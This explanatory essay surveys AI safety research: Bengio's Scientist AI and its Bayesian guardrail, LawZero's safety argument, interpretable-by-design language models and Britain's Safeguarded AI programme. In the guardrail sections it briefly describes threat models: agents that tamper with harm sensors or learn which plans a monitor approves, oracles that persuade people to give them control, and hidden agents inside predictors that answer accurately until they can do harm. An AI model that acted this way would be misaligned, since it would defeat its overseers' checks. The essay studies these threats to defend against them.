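Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, proposes monitoring an AI system with a second one that estimates how likely each action is to cause harm. Unlike a monitor that enforces written rules, the second system could stop a harm that nobody wrote a rule against. People would need to trust it, so Bengio wants it to have no goals of its own and therefore nothing to gain by deceiving them.

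*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called a Scientist AI. It combines a world model, which proposes theories to explain the available data, with an inference machine, which answers questions by weighing those theories. Each answer is a probability. If an engineer asks whether an old bridge will need repairs within five years, the system might return 0.3.

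The theories describe causes and effects in ordinary or formal language, so people can read them. The inference machine is a neural network, and people may not be able to follow its quick answers. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a physicist who knows how water flows but judges a real stream by intuition. They want users to be able to ask for a justification of any answer, and then of each step in that justification.

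The system treats a written claim as evidence that someone wrote it, without assuming the claim is true. If an inspector's report calls a bridge sound, the world model has to explain why the inspector wrote that. The bridge may be sound, the inspector may have been careless, or the owner may have paid for a favorable report. A language model that learns to imitate such reports learns what inspectors tend to write, including their mistakes and lies.

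### Weighing theories by Bayes' rule

Several theories usually fit the same data. The Scientist AI should keep all the plausible ones and weigh them by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) = P(theory) × P(data | theory) / P(data)

P(theory) is the prior, the theory's probability before anyone looks at the data. P(data | theory) is the likelihood, which measures how well the theory predicted the data. The result, P(theory | data), is the posterior, the theory's probability given the data. P(data) is the same for every theory and only makes the posteriors add up to 1.

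Bengio and colleagues would give simpler theories higher priors, halving the prior for each extra bit needed to write a theory down. Suppose the engineers have two theories about the chemical tank. In the simple theory, half of any deviation fades each hour. The weather theory adds that the tank cools more slowly on humid days, which takes ten more bits, so it starts out 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times less probable. If each temperature reading is twice as likely under the weather theory, the two theories are equally probable after ten readings, and after 13 the weather theory is eight times as probable as the simple one.

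To answer a question, the inference machine should average the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability. If two equally probable theories put the chance of overheating at 0.1 and 0.5, the answer is 0.3. Ordinary training might produce a network that relies on just one of the theories and gives a confident answer that ignores the other.

Nobody can list every possible theory, so nobody can calculate the posterior directly. It is much easier to take one theory and multiply its prior by its likelihood. Bengio and colleagues propose using this product to train a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to write each theory with a frequency proportional to its product. In one version, training adjusts the network until, for every theory,

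Z × P(network writes the theory) = P(theory) × P(data | theory)

where Z is a number that the network also learns.

Say there are only three theories, with products of 0.045, 0.004 and 0.001. These add up to 0.05, so the posteriors are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. If Z is 0.05 and the network writes the leading theory 60% of the time, the left side is 0.03 when it should be 0.045, and training makes the network write that theory more often. A well-trained GFlowNet would write the least probable theory 2% of the time, whereas a network that maximised the product would always write the leading one. This difference is important if only the least probable theory predicts a disaster.

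The world model can also generate as many training examples for the inference machine as computing power allows. More computing power should therefore bring the answers closer to the correct posterior, even without new data. As of the 2025 paper, however, researchers had tried these methods only on domain-specific theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

### What it means to have no goals

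Bengio and colleagues say that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others. They think removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. A Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no preferences, and it would act only by answering questions. It would keep no memory between questions, so it couldn't pursue a plan from one to the next.

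Each question should have exactly one correct answer, so that the system can't choose among answers based on their effects. A contradictory question has no single correct answer. If a user asks how likely a flood is, given that a dam both burst and stayed whole, the calculation divides zero by zero, so any answer is consistent with it. Bengio and colleagues would have the system reject such questions.

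Predictions that affect their own outcome cause a similar problem. If the system publishes a 95% chance that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail. If it publishes 5%, the bank may survive. Either prediction would look accurate afterwards. The 2025 paper suggests asking what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, because that question has only one answer.

Researchers had long worried about oracles, AI systems that can only answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, warned that a skilled oracle might persuade people to give it more control. They assumed that the oracle wanted to escape, and one of their designs lets it choose only from a short list of answers that people consider safe. Bengio wants to avoid creating that wish at all. A single probability also leaves little room for persuasion, though the written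 explanations that go with it leave much more.

### A guardrail for another system's actions

A Scientist AI could act as a gatekeeper for an ordinary AI agent. It would consider the plausible interpretations of a safety rule, estimate the probability that a proposed action violates one of them, and block the action if the probability is above a threshold.

Suppose a water company's AI agent proposes changing a disinfectant dose. The company's threshold is a 5% chance of serious harm, and the guardrail has three theories.

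| Theory | Posterior | Chance of harm | Posterior × chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new dose is safe | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| The new dose irritates some people's lungs | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.0016 |
| The new dose dissolves lead from old pipes | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0180 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the last column, about 0.02, so a guardrail that uses the average allows the change. Almost all of that risk comes from the lead theory, which, if true, means the company will probably poison its customers.

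Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, looked for a risk estimate that is unlikely to be too low. They assume that one of the theories is right, but nobody knows which, and the majority could be wrong. Using the highest risk that any theory predicts is always safe, but then one far-fetched theory could block everything. The mathematical problem is to decide which theories are plausible enough to count.

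Their results assume that the list of theories is finite or countable, that it includes the true theory with a prior above zero, and that the guardrail knows the exact posteriors. Developers don't have to define harm formally, but they need data that carry information about it. The paper leaves producing such data to future work.

The simpler result assumes independent observations from a process that doesn't change. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by its predicted harm, picks the theory with the highest product, and uses that theory's estimate of harm. For the water company, this is the lead theory's 0.9. With enough data, the estimate is at least as high as the true theory's. This is because the true theory eventually gets the highest posterior, so the theory the guardrail picks has a posterior no higher than the true theory's but a product at least as high, and its predicted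 harm must therefore be at least as high. The result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees next. For this case, the paper ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if

its posterior ≥ α × (its posterior + the posteriors of all theories ranked above it)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developers choose. The guardrail uses the highest risk that any remaining theory predicts. If P is the true theory's prior, this estimate is at least as high as the true risk at every step with probability at least 1 − α/P.

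This is because the data rarely lower the true theory's posterior by much. Like the measure of risk for the warehouse shelf, 1/(posterior of the true theory) is a supermartingale, so on average it never rises. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1, the chance that its posterior ever falls below 0.005 is at most 5%. A guardrail that keeps every theory with a posterior of at least 0.005 will therefore probably keep the true one.

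Say the water company started with ten theories, each with a prior of 0.1, and the data have practically ruled out seven.

| α | Theories the guardrail keeps | Estimated chance of harm | Decision | The guarantee holds with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Safe, lungs, lead | 0.9 | Block | At least 95% |
| 0.03 | Safe, lungs | 0.02 | Allow | At least 70% |
| 0.09 | Safe | 0.001 | Allow | At least 10% |

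The lead theory drops out when α exceeds 0.02, and the lungs theory at about 0.082. To get a strong guarantee, the company has to let a theory with a 2% posterior block a change that is probably harmless. The company could instead test some old pipes in a laboratory. If the result is 100 times less likely under the lead theory than under the others, that theory's posterior falls to about 0.0002. Even with α at 0.005, the guardrail would then drop the theory and allow the change.

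This remedy works only if someone can run a test on which the theories disagree. It also takes more evidence as theories become more complicated. If the true theory takes 100 bits to write, its prior is about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and a 95% guarantee requires α to be below roughly 4 × 10⁻³². A false theory with the same prior would drop out after about 105 observations that each halve its odds relative to the true theory. But a false theory that fits all past data and predicts disaster only from something nobody has tried would never drop out. Bengio and colleagues list this kind of overcaution among their open problems.

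An agent might also interfere with whatever records the harm, for instance by disabling a lead sensor. While the sensor works, a theory about actual harm and a theory about recorded harm predict the same data, so the data can't distinguish them. With a low enough α, the guardrail will probably keep both. If tampering counts as harmful under the theory about actual harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. If the first attempt succeeds, later data will wrongly favour the theory about recorded harm.

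### The exploding slot machine

The 2024 paper tests these rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features pay. Each of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible lists is a theory. The agent tries to win as much as it can in up to 25 turns, but the machine explodes if a single payout is too high. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail and setting.

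With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every lever, so the agent rarely died but won little. With α close to 1, it rejected few levers and the agent often died. Intermediate values performed about as well as the simple average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as a low α.

For comparison, the researchers gave one guardrail the true theory. It almost eliminated deaths when the threshold was low enough, but not at a threshold of 10%. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying (1 − 0.9²⁵). A guardrail that checks one action at a time therefore needs a threshold far below the total risk people will accept.

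Since each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, the theorem gives a 95% guarantee that the estimates are high enough only when α is below about 0.00005. At much larger values, the guardrail still overestimated the risk far more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly on the less dangerous levers. When a lever had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the danger. A developer who checked only how often the estimates were high enough would miss this.

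The experiment shows that the rules can work when a computer can list every theory and the list is certain to include the true one. A real guardrail would need a neural network to estimate the posteriors and search for the most cautious plausible theory.

### LawZero's work since 2025

Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported $30 million in funding and a team of more than a dozen researchers. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), however, gives the starting funds as $40 million. The backers include the Future of Life Institute, Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026) also lists the Gates Foundation. Bengio said in the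 January 2026 interview relayed by Infobae that he had been desperate about AI three years earlier but was now convinced that people can build AI without hidden goals.

LawZero set out its formal argument in July 2026 in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers one component, the Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement is true. LawZero's announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous system if certain conditions hold.

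The main condition is "consequence-invariance", which means that training never rewards a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. Suppose developers released several versions and kept whichever made the most accurate forecasts. They might select one that causes bank failures by predicting them. Under this condition, they could add a bank's failure to the data for a later training run, but they couldn't use it to choose between versions. A company would have to follow this rule even when its customers clearly preferred one version.

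The central result is an upper limit:

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C × R

A Predictor counts as dangerous if it would probably enable a serious harm even with its own guardrail in place. If we sort randomly initialised Predictors into groups with similar training error, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

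Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a difficult harmful plan requires many coordinated mistakes. If a plan can succeed only when the guardrail misses the danger in 20 separate questions, and a random Predictor independently has a 10% chance of missing it in each, only one Predictor in 10²⁰ would let the plan through. Even if training made such Predictors a million times more common, they would still be extremely rare. They argue that C is small because nothing in consequence-invariant training directly favours dangerous Predictors.

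The mistakes may not be independent, though. A Predictor that wrongly classifies a chemical as harmless could get all 20 questions wrong for the same reason. The share could then be 10% instead of one in 10²⁰, and if training could multiply that share by ten, the limit would be useless. The strength of the result depends on how correlated a real network's errors are, which researchers would have to measure.

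The 2026 paper also specifies what the step for separating claims from facts must achieve, but gives no completed algorithm for it, so engineers couldn't build the Predictor from the paper alone. They could fine-tune an existing language model as a guardrail, which was Bengio's short-term plan in 2025. But that model would already have learned to imitate people, so the safety argument wouldn't apply to it. Bengio and colleagues suggest building such a model as an experiment to compare the two approaches, and want the real Predictor to be trained from scratch.

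### Whether a predictor can stay without goals

A system that predicts what a fraudster will do next needs a good model of the fraudster. Bengio and colleagues reply that predicting an agent is different from being one. A detective can predict a criminal's actions without committing crimes, but that doesn't show what gradient descent will produce inside a network. A theory could also explain the data well while containing an agent that answers accurately until it has a chance to do harm.

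The 2025 paper argues that such theories would have very low posteriors. Adding ten bits of instructions for a hidden agent makes a theory 1,024 times less probable, and planning a takeover would use computation that the network needs for its predictions. Bengio and colleagues say this threat needs more research. Their argument is strongest if the agent is added to a theory that already explains the data. But a short theory might produce an agent that makes the predictions itself, much as a short training program can produce a network with trillions of weights.

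In 2026 they added that a hidden agent in the network would have to appear in the written explanations or make the kind of coordinated errors that their theorem shows are rare. They concede that a network may hold beliefs it can't put into words, so nobody can be sure of drawing out everything it knows. Reading the explanations therefore has the same difficulty as reading a chain of thought, although training would penalise a Scientist AI for explanations with inconsistent probabilities.

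Turning a predictor into an agent on purpose is much easier. A programmer can ask it which action would most probably achieve some goal, carry out that action, add the result to the next question and repeat. The program around the predictor supplies the goal and the memory. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged this in 2025 and proposed having a second Scientist AI check the answers, backed by security measures and laws. Their 2026 theorem does not cover deliberate misuse or agents built around the Predictor. Even a proof that the Predictor has no goals would therefore not rule out goals in a product that contains it.

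### Missing theories and confident mistakes

The 2024 bound doesn't apply if the true theory of the world isn't on the list. Bengio and colleagues reply that the list can include any theory someone could write as a computer program, so it should cover all known science. The practical difficulty is finding the right theory. They compare training to a search for every mountain in the world by someone who can barely see and has only an altimeter. They would give the system all existing scientific theories at the start so that it at least doesn't miss a danger scientists already understand.

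If the water company's guardrail never generated the lead theory, its highest estimate would be 0.02, and no choice of α could raise it. More computing power might help it find the theory. But if the data contain no sign of the danger, even the exact posterior may be wrong, and the 2026 paper claims safety only relative to that posterior.

The network may also estimate the posterior badly. Bengio and colleagues would put an interval around each estimate and block an action if the upper end is too high. If the lead theory weren't on the list and the estimate were 2%, with an interval from 1% to 6%, the company's 5% threshold would block the new dose. Bengio and colleagues would also let the system spend more time on hard questions and give no answer when its uncertainty is too high. These measures help when the network estimates its own uncertainty accurately, but a network that gives a wrong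 probability may also give too narrow an interval.

An agent that learns which plans get approved could find those mistakes. The 2024 paper lists this as an open problem. Bengio's answer, quoted by TRT World, is that the guardrail has to be "at least as smart as the AI agent that it is trying to monitor". That would require training a Scientist AI on the scale of the most advanced commercial systems. LawZero planned to demonstrate the method with open-source models first, then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for the full-sized version.

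## Training networks to have readable internals

Bengio's guardrail, like other large neural networks, would have internals that are hard to understand. Researchers have usually tried to analyze a network's internals after training it. A newer approach changes the training itself so that the finished network has a structure people can read.

An ordinary network is hard to read partly because of superposition. It seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several. If one neuron responds to cats, wine labels and closing brackets, nobody can tell from its activity alone which of them is in the input.

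Researchers can analyse a finished network with tools such as probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a concept in the network's internal activity. If a probe can tell that a sentence is about a woman, the information is present, but the network may never use it. A sparse autoencoder describes the activity at any moment as a combination of a few features from a large set. It can find features for specific concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) cites evidence that autoencoders with different random starting points find different features in the same network, and that random autoencoders do as well as trained ones on some tests.

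*From Found to Designed* (Madsen et al., 2026), a position paper on concepts in language models, says the best approach depends on how much computing power developers have, whether they need to audit a model after training, and how far they are willing to change its architecture. Madsen and colleagues have a stake in this comparison because they work at Guide Labs, which builds interpretable models.

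### Removing most of the connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) describes language models, trained by OpenAI, in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron takes input from only a few places, rather than from every neuron in the previous layer as in the digit reader, so the network can't easily spread one concept over hundreds of neurons.

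Training starts with an ordinary dense network. After each step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps fewer and fewer over the first half of training, until only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later step makes it large enough.

Most of the models had eight layers and learned to predict Python code. To measure how readable the models were, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could still do the task when everything else was frozen at its average activity. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They then counted the circuit's connections. Circuits in sparse models were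 about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on the task collapsed.

One task is to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit does this in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
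2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. A positive value produces a double mark and a negative value a single one.

Suppose the head gives the opening mark a score of 6 and each of nine other tokens a score of 0. Attention is proportional to e raised to the score, so the opening mark gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9), or about 98%, of the attention. If the second neuron's value is +1 at the opening mark and 0 at every other token, the head passes about +0.98 to the end of the string. The actual circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, few enough to draw on one page.

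Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket with a signal and averages that signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in eight tokens give an average of 0.25, and one gives 0.125. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a failure on inputs outside the original task is better evidence of understanding than a tidy diagram.

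A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined weights one at a time. It found that people could explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. However, it noted that one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and the zeros scattered through a sparse model break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues expect better software to narrow the gap but not close it. They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, but think training a frontier model this way will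 be infeasible.

Researchers have tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They train the two together with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and carried the change across to the dense model, which became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on a different task, had a weaker effect. If this works on larger models, developers could train a sparse model to explain one important behaviour, such as deception, without explaining everything else the dense model does.

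### Sending predictions through named concepts

A concept-bottleneck model estimates a value for each of a list of named concepts and then makes its prediction from those values. A model that grades knee X-rays, for example, might first estimate the size of any bone spurs and the width of the joint, and then add these up to get a grade. A doctor who sees that the model has overestimated the size of the bone spurs can correct that number and get a new grade.

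Language needs a much longer list of concepts. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) applied the method to classifying texts, with datasets of more than 500,000 examples. In February 2026, Guide Labs released a general language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that the model can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to concepts people understand, and to its training data.

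To build a list of concepts, Guide Labs used a language model to write about 500 million tags for 44 million passages, then used software to merge the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, each with a name and a description. A smaller model then labelled the training text with these concepts. During training, the network learned to predict the labels as well as missing words.

Steerling gives every possible next token a score, which is a sum of three parts:

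score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Each named concept's contribution to a token's score is its activation, between 0 and 1, times its fixed effect on that token. If "banking" has an activation of 0.9 and an effect of 2 on the word "loan", it adds 1.8 to the score of "loan". Removing "banking" at this point, and changing nothing else, lowers the score by exactly 1.8. Probes and autoencoders can't provide this certainty, because the network wasn't trained to use what they find.

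The network learns the unnamed concepts by itself, and they outnumber the named ones three to one. The remainder holds whatever the concepts don't represent. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving the remainder out, but the model lost so much ability that they put it back.

Concepts account for a reported 87.6% of Steerling's scores, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. For example, if the named concepts add 1 to a token's score, the unnamed ones add 6 and the remainder adds 1, concepts account for 87.5% of the total, but a person can read only 12.5% of it. The main results don't give a separate figure for the named concepts, which an inspector would most want.

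On another measure, an AI judge rated how well the words a concept promotes match its name, and Steerling scored 3.77 out of 5. Madsen and colleagues also tested whether they could make the model write about a concept by strengthening it internally. After the first stage of training, this brought out the concept more strongly than asking for it in the prompt, but the text got much worse, and about a third of the less common concepts never became active. Extra training on this task raised the combined score for concept and quality from 1.02 to 1.15 out of 2, about the same as the 1.16 that a plain request in the prompt had scored before the extra training.

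Tracing text to the training data is less exact. The system retrieves training passages that resemble the output, but Madsen and colleagues don't claim that those passages caused the output. A lawyer could use the retrieved passages to look for copied text, but not to prove where a model learned something.

### How far behind the readable models are

To measure the penalty from adding the concept layer, Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without it, across a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. They concluded that the layer imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale, and that the measures of readability improve as models grow.

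The comparison exaggerates how quickly the readable models improve with scale. The list of concepts stayed the same length, so the layer took up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% of Steerling, and it held back the smallest models most. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. They also don't report results for an ordinary model matched to Steerling, so its loss in performance at 8 billion parameters has to be estimated by comparing it with other developers' models.

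| Model | Average on seven tests, before instruction training | Average on six tests, after instruction training |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

Before instruction training, which teaches a model to follow requests, Steerling was about 6 points below the average of the other five. That is respectable, since the others used at least twice as much computing power, and some used far more. After this training, it was about 12 points below. The developers used different data for instruction training, so the concept layer may not have caused the larger gap.

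In August 2026, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* described Steerling as the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Training Steerling took about 7.6 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Outside estimates of the training computation for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 250 times as many.

The gap in ability is just as wide. After instruction training, Steerling solved 49.2% of a set of school-level arithmetic word problems and scored 29.5% on a four-choice test of graduate-level science, where guessing gets 25%. GPT-6 Astra can apparently solve many half-hour mathematics competition problems without written reasoning. A readable model could not currently replace a frontier model.

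### Turning a network into a program

Some researchers want to replace the network altogether. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, a method that trains a small network on a task, works out what the network has learned and writes the result as Python code.

Suppose a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and has to report whether it has seen an odd number of 1s. After training, it keeps a single internal number, which is always close to 0.1 or 0.9. A program can round these values to 0 and 1 and record what the network does in each case. Reading a 0 leaves the state as it was, and reading a 1 switches it. The program then looks for a short formula that fits all four combinations of state and input:

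new state = (old state + input) mod 2

Here "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. People can read this line, run it without the network and have a verifier check it against a specification.

Michaud and colleagues tried 62 tasks, such as adding binary numbers, using small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time. Their method, MIPS, produced a working program for 32 of the tasks but none for the rest. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 didn't. When MIPS succeeds, the program also takes less computation to run than the network.

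The method depends on the network's internal states falling into a few distinct values, but a language model's internal state has thousands of dimensions that vary continuously. Much of a language model's knowledge also consists of facts and associations that no short formula could express. Later work has looked for programs in parts of larger models, such as attention in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026). A program that describes an attention head could help an inspector, but it wouldn't by itself replace the rest of the model.

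### From readable parts to the whole network

A concept may encode more than its name describes. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. An inspector checking a hiring model for gender bias might see only an innocent interest in sports, even though the arithmetic of the score would be exact and removing "sports" would have the predicted effect on the next token. To discourage this, Guide Labs often replaced the network's own estimates with the correct labels during training, so that extra information in the estimates wouldn't reach the output.

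In a forum discussion of the *Steerling-8B* release, one commenter worried that training a network to match concept labels could make it look interpretable while the labels had no effect on its decisions. Grading a chain of thought carries a similar risk. The objection isn't quite right about Steerling, because its concepts do go into the final sum. The more serious problem is that the rest of the network, which contains almost all of the 8 billion parameters, determines how active each concept is. If Steerling refuses a loan because "financial risk" is high, the concept layer doesn't show why it is high. Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim the whole model is understandable.

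Further training can also undo some of the separation between concepts. During instruction training, a measure of overlap between Steerling's named and unnamed concepts rose from 1.5 to 2.9, although the other measures held steady or improved slightly. Developers who fine-tune such a model would have to check its readability again.

People can follow a sparse transformer's computation from input to output, but only for very small tasks. Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. At that rate, 10,000 behaviours would take one person about 40 years, and a useful language model has many more. The circuits' parts also have other functions. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues add that their circuits don't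 meet the strictest tests of whether an explanation matches what the network does.

AI systems could do much of this reading, and Gao and colleagues hope that sparse circuits will make it easier for them. People would then have to trust the AI systems' explanations or find a way to check them, such as testing predictions like the one about long lists.

Even a complete explanation wouldn't limit what a network can do. Guide Labs suggests that turning concepts up or down could replace thousands of examples in safety training. Steerling suppresses a concept by shifting its internal state away from that concept and lowering the scores of associated words. Suppressing "explosives" would make words about explosives less likely, but the model might still describe how to make them in cooking terms. The published steering scores measure whether the model can write fluently about a chosen concept,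 not whether a suppressed concept stays suppressed when a user tries to bring it back.

### Learning from a network without using it

Microscope AI is a different use for readable networks, usually credited to Chris Olah, a pioneer in studying the internals of neural networks. Developers would train a network to predict some part of the world but never let it act or give advice. Researchers would study its internals to find out what it had learned, then use that knowledge themselves. For example, if a medical network found a pattern in blood tests that predicts Alzheimer's disease, doctors could learn the pattern and use it without the network.

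Microscope AI would avoid most of the danger of an AI agent, because people would read knowledge out of the network and make every decision themselves. They could still act on something false that they had read there, so they would need to test it first. Microscope AI also requires much better tools than researchers have. Researchers would need to learn something new about the world, not just facts about the network, such as that it contains a detector for quotation marks.

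MIPS extracts a program from a trained network, so people can keep the program and throw away the network. It does this on a very small scale, and people already knew how to solve the tasks it was tested on.

The nearest thing to a success comes from chess. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched the internals of AlphaZero for concepts that seemed to be missing from human play. They showed four grandmasters what AlphaZero would do in positions that illustrated these concepts. All four then did better on new positions of the same kind. So people can learn from a network's internals, though the study tested only grandmasters.

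That experiment fell short of microscope AI in one respect, because the researchers used AlphaZero's own moves as the lessons. Ideas are also easier to test in chess than in most subjects, because anyone can play them out. Doctors would need years of clinical research to find out whether a pattern in blood tests was real.

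## The British Safeguarded AI programme and its change of course

In 2024 the British funding agency ARIA set out to build the architecture that combines a world model, a specification and a verifier, and to test it on real infrastructure. It committed £59m to the programme, called Safeguarded AI, and chose David Dalrymple to direct it. ARIA wanted AI to come with quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. About two years later, it had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and the second round of applications.

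### The plan of 2024

Dalrymple divided the work into three parts and matched each with a doubt that he wanted to disprove.

| Part | What it would produce | The doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language for world models and specifications, software to store them, and a proof checker | Nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world |
| Machine learning | AI that helps experts write models, searches for proofs and trains controllers that a verifier can check | A provably safe system couldn't compete with an ordinary one |
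| Applications | A gatekeeper in everyday use at a real organisation | Even if it could compete, everyone would use ordinary AI |

Dalrymple wanted the programme to end with an AI system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) gave balancing electricity grids and optimising clinical trials as examples. He looked for problems that scientists already understand and can measure, and that are hard mainly because they have many interacting parts, and a power grid fits this description well. A grid was a sensible first demonstration, but success there wouldn't have shown that the method works where the science is unsettled.

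Dalrymple also hoped to change how countries compete over AI. He thought rival powers might agree to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees if scientists were convinced that this path could reduce the danger from rogue AI to an acceptable level in less than 15 years and would meanwhile deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI.

He based this on a simplified game. The version below shows invented payoffs for one of two rival powers. These payoffs already include the chance that unconstrained AI ends in catastrophe.

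| | Rival uses gatekeepers | Rival uses unconstrained AI |
|---|---|---|
| This power uses gatekeepers | 100 | 12 |
| This power uses unconstrained AI | 78 | 40 |

Neither power gains by switching alone when both use gatekeepers, because its payoff would fall from 100 to 78, or when both use unconstrained AI, because its payoff would fall from 40 to 12. Each of these outcomes is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Now suppose gatekeepers take 40 years to develop, or earn very little in the meantime, so the 100 falls to 70. Each power would then do better by breaking the agreement and collecting 78, and the only remaining equilibrium would be the one in which both use unconstrained AI. Dalrymple's case therefore depended on both how long gatekeepers would take to develop and how much they would earn in the meantime.

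A power also has to expect its rival to cooperate. If p is the probability that the rival uses gatekeepers, this power should use them too only if

100p + 12(1 − p) > 78p + 40(1 − p)

which requires p to be above 56%.

ARIA planned to make the tools open-source, partly so that countries that reached an agreement could one day check proof certificates from each other's AI systems. It planned to keep the machine-learning work secret by default, because Dalrymple expected that work to make AI easier to misuse as well as less prone to accidents.

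### Why anyone would accept a gatekeeper

Dalrymple wrote that the safety of a system doesn't matter "unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". A gatekeeper costs money because experts have to write and maintain the world model. It also blocks profitable actions that it can't prove are safe. The buyer pays these costs, while much of the benefit goes to other people.

Suppose a grid operator could save £30m a year with ordinary AI or £20m with a gatekeeper. Ordinary AI adds a 1 in 500 chance each year of a blackout that costs the country £10bn, so the expected damage is £20m a year. If the operator had to pay for all the damage, ordinary AI would be worth only £10m a year to it, and it would choose the gatekeeper. If it had to pay only £1bn, its expected loss would be £2m a year and ordinary AI would be worth £28m, so it would choose ordinary AI even though the country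 would be better off with the gatekeeper. Better engineering can narrow the gap in savings, but regulators and courts decide how much of the damage the operator pays for.

Dalrymple's answer was to start in fields where AI was not being used because it was too unreliable. There, a gatekeeper only has to outperform the existing methods. This advantage may not last, because customers may accept ordinary AI as it becomes more reliable, even without proof that it is safe. After hearing from outside experts, Dalrymple moved the first, small grants for applications to an earlier stage, so that teams could learn what customers needed before others built the tools.

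### The £18m organisation

ARIA planned to give the machine-learning work to a single new or existing non-profit. In April 2025 ARIA offered a total of £1m to up to five teams, which would spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The winner would have to turn human knowledge into world models that people can audit, reason consistently from those models, verify that plans are safe, and train controllers that come with a safe backup.

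In the design, AI systems at or below human level would help experts write the world model and the specification. A much more capable system, too dangerous to deploy directly, would stay in a secure facility and produce solutions with proofs about them. Only solutions whose proofs passed checking would leave the facility.

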